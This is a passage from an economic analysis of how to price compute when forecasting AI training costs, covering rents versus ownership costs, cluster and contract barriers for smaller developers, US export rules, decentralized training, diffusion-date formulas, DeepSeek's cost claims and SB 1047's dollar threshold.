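Analysts who use ownership cost for frontier labs can point out that the labs plan their largest runs long in advance and get much of their compute from their own hardware or multi-year contracts. The short-term market is also too small to be a realistic alternative for a whole fleet. A lab that tried to rent out 300,000 chips at once would have to accept less than the current rent, and some contracts may forbid subletting, so valuing every hour in the fleet at the highest current rent would exaggerate what the lab gives up by training.

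One argument for valuing an extra hour at market rent is that labs pay high prices when they need more compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on compute it knew was expensive, so it presumably expected the extra hours to be worth at least their price. Google also paid for expensive compute, despite owning cheaper chips. The purchase price of existing hardware is a past cost that no decision about how to use the hardware can change. If a lab values a training hour at its ownership cost of $2 when customers would pay $6 for it, the lab will train too much and serve customers too little.

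Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different decisions. Which one applies depends on whether a larger training run would change how much compute the lab buys. If the lab can still order capacity for the run, the relevant cost is the price of that capacity. For a run in 2029, that is the cost of owning the compute or renting it on a long contract, and for a run next spring, it is the short-term bulk rent. If it is too late to order more, the relevant cost is the revenue or research that the run displaces.

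Market rent is a useful estimate of that displaced value only when the lab is renting extra capacity or could rent out its own. During a severe shortage, the value may be higher than any quoted rent because nobody has a large cluster available. In a glut, it may be lower because the lab's own chips are idle and it can't find anyone to rent them.

Whether compute is priced by rent or ownership cost matters less when anyone can buy more chips and few sit idle, as with Epoch AI's matching estimates for Grok 4. The 2026 shortage opened a gap between rents and ownership costs. The 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $35 million to $55 million at the estimated cost of the TPU lease, and between $220 million and $310 million at SpaceX's implied prices for Anthropic.

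Even $310 million is about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A lab of that size can afford a run on this scale at any of these prices. The marginal price matters more for how many experiments it runs beforehand, how many customers it serves during the run, and whether its next run is ten times larger.

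## What smaller developers need besides an affordable price

A smaller developer with $165 million can afford the 70 million H100-hours in the worked example at $2.35 each. It also needs a provider willing to rent it thousands of chips that can work together on one model for weeks or months, because it can't train the model on hours scattered over many sites and years.

### Chips that can work as one cluster

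In a common training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and reads a different part of the text. The groups combine their changes to the model's parameters after each step, before starting the next. For a model with one trillion parameters, one set of changes takes up about 2,000 GB. If each step covers 50 million fragments of text, a run over 17 trillion fragments takes 340,000 steps. To finish in 29 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s has about seven seconds per step.

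Inside a data center, 1,000 chips that share one copy of the model can each send 2 GB in 0.04 seconds over a 400-gigabit connection. Sending the full 2,000 GB over a one-gigabit internet line takes almost four and a half hours, so 340,000 transfers would take over 170 years. McDougall and colleagues note that the usual methods also assume that all the chips are similar and that a single organization is in charge.

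Very large training runs strain even the networks inside data centers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that data movement limits runs larger than 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 20 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so a smaller developer with a well-built cluster won't reach the limit soon.

The cluster can be spread across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a company could build smaller data centers in different regions and coordinate them as one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI have already combined several data centers to train frontier models. But this mainly helps companies that control several large sites and the links between them. A developer that rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers usually has no such links.

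A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, but the frontier advances in the meantime. On 5,000 H100s, the example run takes 19 months. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use about 13 times as much compute when the example run finishes as when it started.

### How cluster size affects the price

Large buyers usually expect a discount, and SpaceX gave them one until November 2026. It charged $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while SemiAnalysis put its bulk price at $10 to $12, so small customers paid 25–55% more. In late November, 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX had cut the small-cluster price to $10 to $12, about the same as the bulk price.

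Small customers cost more to serve because each needs its own contract and support, but that cost doesn't disappear in a few weeks. SpaceX's sudden price cut therefore suggests that most of the gap was a scarcity premium, paid by customers who couldn't find chips elsewhere. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the same explanation and adds that rents had still been rising a few weeks earlier. In the same week, Ornn's index of completed rentals was $9.07 for the B200, down 8.8% from its November peak, and $10.87 for the B300, down 24% from mid-October. SpaceX's new price was therefore close to what other customers were paying.

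The bulk discount could return. SpaceX agreed its bulk prices during the shortage, and large customers may get lower ones when they renew.

EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk's statement of November 28 that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them significantly. He also said that SpaceX's average price per GPU was rising. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), published on December 7, he says prices are falling only for small clusters that don't need fast networking. The investor Gavin Baker says in the same article that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs couldn't find enough capacity, even when they offered more than November prices.

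Neither man gives figures, and both stand to gain from high rents, Musk as a seller and Baker as an early investor in Nvidia. SpaceX was also offering a discount on the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up, so at least one large cluster of older chips was available. Still, the distinction is plausible, because training needs fast links between chips much more than many other uses do.

For a forecaster, the links between chips may matter more than the number of chips. Connected by fast links, 5,000 GB200s could finish the 10^26 FLOP training run in under eight months, but otherwise they are better suited to serving customers or running many small experiments. A fall in the price of loosely connected chips therefore doesn't mean training has become cheaper.

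### Minimum terms, advance payments and credit

A provider may also refuse to rent a cluster for only the length of the training run. According to SemiAnalysis, most large neoclouds want contracts of at least one year and prefer two or three. The table shows what a one-year minimum would cost the developer in the worked example, at $2.35 per GPU-hour with the usual 25% paid in advance.

| H100s rented | Length of the run | Cost of the hours the run uses | Cost of a one-year contract | Paid in advance |
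|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6 months | $165 million | $206 million | $51 million |
| 20,000 | 4.8 months | $165 million | $412 million | $103 million |
| 100,000 | 29 days | $165 million | $2.06 billion | $515 million |

The formula gives the same cost for a run in all three rows, but a developer with $200 million can't afford any of these contracts, and one with $210 million can afford only the slowest. A developer can use the remaining hours for experiments or sublet them if the contract allows it.

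During the shortage of early 2026, developers who could afford compute couldn't always get it. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Providers could choose their customers and set contract start and end dates. Frontier labs also kept renewing their leases on older H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips didn't return to the market. Some smaller labs responded by seeking contracts of more than four years and agreeing to pay over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts that long.

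A provider can have good reasons to turn down a higher bid. Suppose a frontier lab offers $3 per GPU-hour for five years and a start-up offers $4 for one year. If the provider accepts the start-up's offer, it has to earn an average of $2.75 over the other four years to match the lab's offer. A provider that expects rents to average less than that would do better with the lab. One large contract also takes less sales work than dozens of small ones.

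Credit widens the difference. If lenders charge a neocloud 5.75% interest when a strong company guarantees the rent and 15% when the tenant is a start-up, the H100 server in Feng and Stiller's example costs 43 cents more per busy GPU-hour with the start-up as tenant. At worst, the neocloud can't get the loan and doesn't build the cluster.

These barriers should weaken if supply grows faster than demand. Parekh cites a June 2026 estimate by JPMorgan that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Providers with idle clusters will probably accept shorter contracts and smaller advance payments, but lenders will still prefer tenants with good credit.

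### Legal access to chips

Some developers can't legally rent a large cluster at any price. Because US rules restrict exports of advanced chips to China, many Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this in November 2026, saying it was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing export restrictions (BIS, 2026).

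The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips are for a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance".

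An H100 rates about 15,800 on this measure, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or only about 300 of the faster GB200s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives nearly the same conversion per GPU for an earlier rule, with 790 million units equal to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs.

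At 40% utilization, 760 H100s can do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than half of what was used to train GPT-4. The run in the worked example would take more than ten years on these chips. A developer can't avoid the limit by renting 760 chips at each of several connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together.

Data centers that already provided more than this amount must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian or Malaysian developer that wants to own a cluster may therefore need a licence even if it has no Chinese customers.

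Suppliers' own caution can restrict access further. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After it came out, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) described reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks had also put related loans on hold, and data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

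Chinese developers still have some access to compute. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, and estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. Chinese companies can also use domestic chips. A forecast for these developers depends at least as much on licences and enforcement as on public rental prices.

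### The cost of experiments and staff

Before a final run, developers train smaller models to compare designs, data and settings, and some of these attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments bring the total compute bill to between 1.2 and 4 times the cost of the final run. For the worked example, the total would be $198 million to $660 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of released models used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At that ratio, a developer with a $165 million final run would spend $1.65 billion on research and development compute in total. But the other 90% of OpenAI's compute included unreleased models and work on later ones, so a developer that wants to build one model with known methods would need less than ten times the cost of its final run.

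The most famous low figure comes from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. This figure also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated. It covers the official training at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

A lack of compute for experiments makes it harder to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also reports that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute, so efficient methods can make up for part of the difference. In EconoTimes' December report, Baker argues that total training bills could keep growing even if the final run cost almost nothing, because AI-assisted research lets teams run more experiments.

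Staff can cost almost as much as compute. Cottier and colleagues' cost breakdown of four models implies that the developers spent between 45 cents and a little over a dollar on research staff for every dollar of computing hardware. Adding staff at those ratios raises the worked example's cost to between about $290 million and $1.35 billion.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and compute spending has grown quickly since, so staff may now account for a smaller share of costs at frontier labs. A smaller developer can't shrink its team in proportion to its training run. For example, 50 researchers at $500,000 a year each add $25 million. That is 15% of the $165 million compute bill in the worked example, but about 150% of the $16.5 million bill for a run a tenth as large. AI tools may let small teams do more of this work, though they also increase the demand for compute.

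### Public and subsidized compute

Public programs can remove the price barrier. Several European governments have built supercomputers that approved researchers can use for free, and some also admit start-ups. Their largest machines use Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU as fast as an H100. The table shows how long each machine would need for the 10^26 FLOP run if it did nothing else.

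| Machine | Opened | GH200s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 2025 | 5,448 | 18 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | 2024 | 10,752 | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | 2025 | About 24,000 | 4 months |

Many projects share these machines. Giving one model all of JUPITER for four months would mean turning every other project away, even if the run were free to its developer.

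The Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025, shows what a project can train on a public supercomputer when it gets a large share of the machine. Researchers trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on Alps using 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is 30% of GPT-4's compute and one-sixteenth of the compute in the worked example.

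India instead subsidizes the rent. In 2025 its government offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 GPUs to rent from private providers, at an average of around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. At that price, the 70 million GPU-hours in the example would cost about $53 million. But the program includes several kinds of chip at different providers, so no developer can rent all 38,000 as one cluster. One of the largest early grants gave the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for about six months. At 40% utilization, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, slightly more than training GPT-4 took.

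Grants of this size can let a few selected developers train models at the 2023 frontier, but matching the largest training runs of 2026 would take far larger grants. Even with all of JUPITER, a developer would need over three years to match GPT-6 Astra's training run.

### Training over the internet

Developers can also try to do without a cluster by pooling chips that belong to many people. The chips then have to exchange less data so that training works over slow connections. Agora, a project described by McDougall and colleagues, divides a model into stages and gives each participant one. Each participant sends compressed results to the holder of the next stage, and the training run continues when participants leave.

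Agora's largest demonstration, in July 2026, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The run took 40 days and used 330 contributing machines, most with consumer GPUs. Per unit of computing capacity, it processed 63% as much text as a centralized H100 cluster, and the model was nearly as good as one from a comparable centralized run.

At that efficiency, consumer cards can compete on price. If an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, a set of consumer cards with the same total peak speed would break even at about $1.48 an hour. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's speed, so it would have to cost less than 31 cents an hour. Electricity at 15 cents per kWh accounts for at most 9 cents of that, so people who already own a card could supply compute for less than the market rent.

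The difficulty is the size of the runs, which the table compares with the worked example and GPT-6 Astra. Fragment counts are in trillions, and the FLOP figures come from the six-FLOP rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Fragments read | FLOP | The example is larger by | Astra is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 times | 17,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 times | 39,000 times |
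| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1 (assumed) | 4.3 × 10^23 | 230 times | 2,300 times |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone could join it, whereas INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants. The model was competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, which were far below the frontier, though differences in their data make the comparison rough.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. At the speed of the Pluralis run, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 40 days would take about 1.3 million contributed machines. A project could use fewer machines if more people contributed data-center GPUs, but it would then compete with everyone else for those scarce chips.

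Pooling compute can also change who controls the resulting model. In Agora, no participant ever holds the complete model. That may suit a public project, but a company that wants to sell access to its own model would have to arrange the run differently. The gap in scale also matters to governments, because many proposals for monitoring AI training assume that frontier runs need large data centers that regulators can find.

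## How the choice of price changes forecasts of diffusion

Suppose a smaller developer has a willing provider, the legal right to use the chips and a capable team, and lacks only the money. The simplest forecast of when it can afford a training run needs three numbers: the cost of the run today (C), the developer's budget (B) and the factor by which the cost falls each year (g). After t years the run costs C / g^t, and the developer can afford it once this is no higher than B. Solving for t gives:

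> years to wait = ln(C / B) / ln g

If a run costs $160 million, the budget is $40 million and the cost halves every year, the wait is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Now suppose the forecaster used a price that was too high by a factor of k. The estimated cost is then kC instead of C. Since ln(kC / B) equals ln k + ln(C / B), the forecast date moves back by a fixed amount:

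> delay in years = ln k / ln g

The delay does not depend on the cost of the run or the budget, so it is the same for a university and a large company. If the price used in the forecast is too low, k is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the forecast date is too early.

The two H100 prices in the worked example differ by a factor of 4.3. If costs fall threefold a year, choosing the higher price delays the forecast date by 1.3 years. If they fall only 1.4-fold a year, it delays the date by 4.3 years. A growing budget shortens the delay, because g in the formula is then multiplied by the budget's yearly growth factor. For a developer whose budget doubles each year, the 4.3-year delay falls to 1.4 years.

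### How fast costs fall

The right value of g depends on what the developer wants to do. Only cheaper hardware lowers the cost of repeating a run with a fixed number of FLOP. The cost of building a model as capable as an existing one also falls with better algorithms and data, because they reduce the FLOP required. In that case, g is the hardware factor multiplied by the software factor.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses an estimate that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, which makes g about 1.4. Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 gives 1.49. The rate is about the same over a longer period. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, which is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or about 49% a year over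 nine years.

Rates measured over short periods can differ widely. A 4.3-fold price error would shift the forecast date by 25 years at the 6% annual rate that Epoch AI measured up to mid-2024, but by about two years at the yearly doubling that followed.

Estimates for software vary much more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, and tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*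 gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment closer to a smaller developer's situation. They trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

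The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's hardware factor of 1.49.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Source of the estimate | Combined g | Delay from a price 4.3 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the run has a fixed size | | 1.49 | 3.7 years |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 | 20 months |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 2.8 | 17 months |
| 2.83-fold | Halving every eight months | 4.2 | 12 months |
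| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 15 | 6 to 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 89 | 4 months |

Two examples in Pilz and colleagues measure the combined fall in dollars. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a factor of 3.2 a year. Both performance targets are old and easy, but these rates are closer to the middle of the table than to either end.

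The software estimates disagree partly because few developers publish their training compute and partly because "the same ability" is hard to define. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale. Their estimates of software progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A single scale can still hide differences in specific abilities. For example, they find that Claude models do better on a coding test than their overall ability predicts.

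Epoch AI also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold improvement, yet their designs don't look that different. Better data, including text written by stronger models, probably explains much of the gain. A smaller developer can also train on such text if someone else has already built the stronger model and allows it.

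The rest may come from a few methods that save more compute in larger runs. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A developer that can afford only a small run would therefore gain less from these methods than the frontier labs did.

The pace may also have increased in 2026. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the prediction error of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this acceleration. If the rest comes from methods that OpenAI keeps to itself, g has risen for OpenAI but not yet for anyone else.

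### From a range of prices to a range of dates

The table is for a developer with a fixed budget of $50 million for the final run in December 2026. It uses four H100 prices from earlier in the year as if they were December prices. The first column of dates shows when the developer could afford to repeat the 10^26 FLOP run, and the other two show when it could afford to match the ability that such a run gives today.

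| H100 price per hour | Cost today | Same FLOP, g = 1.49 | Same ability, g = 4.2 | Same ability, g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35, one-year contract | $165 million | Late 2029 | October 2027 | May 2027 |
| $2.74, neocloud transactions | $192 million | Spring 2030 | November 2027 | June 2027 |
| $3.92, median posted on-demand rate | $275 million | Early 2031 | February 2028 | July 2027 |
| $10.08, hyperscalers' on-demand list price | $708 million | Mid-2033 | October 2028 | November 2027 |

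The choice of price moves the date by over three and a half years in the first column and by about six months in the last. A forecaster interested in a fixed number of FLOP therefore needs to choose the price carefully, but the choice matters much less to one who expects very fast software progress.

Uncertainty about g widens the ranges further. With Epoch AI's interval for hardware (36% to 66% a year), the developer could afford the same FLOP between April 2029 and July 2035. With its interval for software and the central hardware estimate, the developer could afford the same ability between March 2027 and May 2029. These dates combine the extremes of both inputs, so the true dates probably lie well inside the ranges.

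Forecasts based on list prices put diffusion too late, because developers with tens of millions of dollars to spend can usually negotiate or go to a cheaper provider. Using the cheapest marketplace offers leads to dates that are too early. In November 2026 the small provider Beam listed an H200 at $2.09 an hour, while SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour for each of the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up. Only SpaceX was offering enough chips to finish the run in months. A forecaster who used Beam's price would put the date seven months too early for a model of the same ability, or more than two years too early for a run of the same FLOP.

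### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If a forecaster's price is wrong by the same factor for every developer and every year, many conclusions remain valid. A run with ten times the FLOP still costs ten times as much, and the growth rate of costs does not change. This is why the two methods of Cottier and colleagues could produce cost levels that differed twofold but nearly the same growth rate. For the same reason, Epoch AI expressed more confidence in the growth rates in its 2023 study than in the dollar figures.

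The wait between two developers also doesn't depend on the price of compute if both pay the same price. Suppose a frontier lab has $500 million for a run and a smaller developer has $50 million. If g is 4.2, the smaller developer can afford any given level of ability 19 months after the lab. Doubling the price delays both by six months, so the wait between them is still 19 months.

A hidden discount for the lab changes the forecast. If the lab pays half as much per GPU-hour, its budget buys twice the compute, and the wait grows from 19 months to 25. For a fixed number of FLOP, the wait grows from 5.8 years to 7.5.

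The discount can be larger than that. In Cape Fear Advisors' figures, the price per megawatt of capacity is 2.1 to 4.1 times as high on contracts of three to six months as on five-year contracts. A developer that wants chips for a single run may have to pay the short-term price, while a lab with five years of work can get the long-term one. If their budgets were equal, the developer paying the short-term price would then reach the same ability 6 to 12 months after the lab. But frontier labs buy short-term capacity too. The same newsletter cites an HSBC estimate that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google cost $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, a range that includes the short-term price. Outsiders who haven't seen the contracts can't tell how much of its compute a lab buys at the lower price.

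This secrecy adds little error to a forecast that starts from a run's FLOP and the price a smaller developer would pay, but it adds more to one that starts from a lab's spending. Suppose the press reports that a lab spent $200 million on a run, and a forecaster asks when a developer with $50 million could repeat it. If the developer has to pay twice the lab's price, the run would cost it $400 million. A forecast based on the $200 million figure would then be six months too early for when the developer could match the model's ability, and 1.7 years too early for when it could match the run's FLOP.

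When large buyers' discounts change over time, list prices also misstate the trend in what those buyers pay. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the price hyperscalers paid for H100 servers fell about 30% between 2023 and 2025, while publicly listed prices hardly changed. If costs for large buyers fell by a factor of 1.49 a year, a forecaster relying on such listings would have measured a factor of only about 1.25. A tenfold fall in cost takes just under six years at the first rate and over ten at the second.

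### Why cheaper compute also helps the leaders

A forecast of when smaller developers will reach today's frontier doesn't predict where the frontier will be by then. Pilz and colleagues analyse this with a model that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had applied to data. In their version, a developer's spending and the price of hardware determine how much compute it gets, and its algorithms determine how much performance it gets from that compute. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms each have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, including for the developers who already lead.

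An invented example shows how the two effects work together. Three developers have $500 million, $50 million and $5 million to spend on a training run, and a new ability costs $2.1 billion at first. If g is 4.2, the first developer can afford it after one year, the second after 2.6 years and the third after 4.2 years. By then, the first developer's $500 million buys as much effective compute as $210 billion would have bought at the start. All three can now afford the ability, but the first developer still has 100 times the compute of the third.

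In practice, leading developers also raise their spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A smaller developer whose budget grows more slowly falls further behind in compute each year, even as it gains abilities that were once out of its reach. A forecaster can therefore give a date when that developer could afford a frontier run only by defining the frontier as a fixed level.

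Pilz and colleagues point out that efficiency gains reach developers unequally. Besides the price advantage of in-house chips, a frontier lab may have secret algorithms. Such a lab has both a lower price and a lower FLOP requirement in the formula, so the two advantages multiply.

The lead matters less where better performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget added little after that. But in trading or law, a small edge over an opponent can be worth a lot. If a leader releases its model's parameters, other developers get the ability without paying for a training run, so the price of compute is largely irrelevant to that step of diffusion.

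For dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, Pilz and colleagues care most about the time between a leading developer discovering the ability and less responsible developers reproducing it. They want governments and leading labs to use that time to prepare defences. If a forecaster overestimates what smaller developers pay for compute, governments will believe they have more time than they do.

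### When rents rise

All of these forecasts assume that compute gets cheaper. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, the company's chief executive, recalls that people used to ask why anyone needed a price index when compute would only get cheaper. Rents for all chips fell that year, but from the following January, on-demand rents at neoclouds rose 15–20% for the A100, H100 and B200.

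Silicon Data's own forward curve did not predict the rise. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the curve as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices. In November 2025, it implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. In November 2026, the index was $7.21, 84% higher. The 31 million B200-hours needed for the 10^26 FLOP run would have cost $121 million at the expected price, but cost about $223 million at the actual one. A developer that had set aside $150 million would have been about $73 million short, and would have to wait another year even if rents started falling 1.49-fold a year.

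This miss shows that forward curves can be wrong by almost a factor of two within a year, during a shortage that few had foreseen, though one miss doesn't make them useless. The investor news site Parameter reported that delivery dates for Blackwell chips stretched into the middle of 2026, contrary to assumptions about supply.

When rents rise, g for a fixed number of FLOP is below 1, and a developer that can't yet afford the run gets no closer to affording it. At one-year H100 contract prices, a developer with $120 million could have paid for the 10^26 FLOP run in October 2025 but not in March 2026. A given ability can still spread to more developers if the FLOP needed for it fall fast enough. If they halve every eight months, they fell by about 35% in those five months, and the cost of matching the ability fell by about 10% despite the higher rents.

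Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year comes from purchase prices, so it can't capture changes in rents like this year's. For a run in the next year or two, a renter should use the range of recent rents and allow for an increase. For a run in 2030, the long-run trend in hardware is a better guide, since rents tend to return towards the cost of owning newer chips. The excess supply that The Information described in November 2026 suggests rents may already be falling.

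Prices for AI services are no substitute for GPU rents. Phillips (2026) explains in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the two moved in opposite directions in 2026. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed down what customers pay per token, while GPU rents rose. Anyone who used token prices to estimate g would have concluded that training was getting cheaper when renters were paying more.

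### What published costs and forecasts assume

DeepSeek's estimate that V3 cost $5.576 million to train depends on an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Of those hours, 2.664 million went to the main stage of training, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to final adjustments.

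DeepSeek's count of hours is probably about right. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) recalculates it from the sizes of the model and its training data and gets about 2.5 million, only 10% fewer. But it puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 an hour. At the hyperscalers' June 2026 list price, DeepSeek's hours would cost $28 million.

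The public dispute was mostly about the research and experiments that the $5.6 million leaves out. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the claim that this figure was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis responded to such comparisons by saying that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that DeepSeek's lower cost was roughly in line with the normal yearly fall in costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess that costs fall about fourfold a year.

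SemiAnalysis's total covers hardware bought over several years and also used for other models, so it does not measure the cost of a single training run. Amodei's comparison is the fairest of these because it sets one training run against another, though he had an interest in making it as the chief executive of a rival company.

Which figure a forecaster should use depends on who is trying to catch up. A developer that copies V3's published methods can skip much of the research, so its cost may be close to the rent for the final run. One that has to find its own methods needs a larger budget, and the research left out of the final-run figure acts like a factor k in the formula. If g is 4.2, total compute of 1.2 to 4 times the final run delays the date by six weeks to a year. Total compute of ten times the final run, as in OpenAI's 2024 research budget, delays it by 19 months. Buying 2,048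 chips, the number DeepSeek used, would have cost a developer about $60 million at the H100's average price in 2023, not including servers.

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast took its $233 billion threshold from earlier work by Ajeya Cotra. It calculated the hourly cost of a GPU by spreading the purchase price over two years of continuous use, leaving out energy, networking and the rest of the server. For a $30,000 H100, that comes to $1.71 an hour, almost exactly the one-year contract price of October 2025, because the short assumed lifespan happens to offset the missing costs. The forecast treated cloud prices, especially on-demand ones, as an upper bound on what developers paid.

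Its slower forecast starts from a training run costing $380 million in 2025, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. At the assumed rate of 1.58-fold a year, that interval alone spans about seven years of growth. The forecast date is 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062.

### Dollar thresholds in law

California's SB 1047 would have required safety measures from the developers of the largest AI models. At first it would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

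A market price is the same for all developers, so Google's cheap TPUs wouldn't have exempted it from the rules, and a start-up wouldn't have become subject to them just by paying a high rent. But the bill didn't specify which market prices to average. A run slightly larger than the worked example costs more than $100 million at any H100 price above $1.42 an hour, so in 2026 both the contract price and the hyperscalers' list price would have put it over the limit.

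The choice of price would have mattered later. If prices fall by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost of a run of that size drops below $100 million in early 2028 at the contract price and in late 2031 at the list price. Developers could have avoided more than three years of regulation by arguing for the lower average. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but the $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation.

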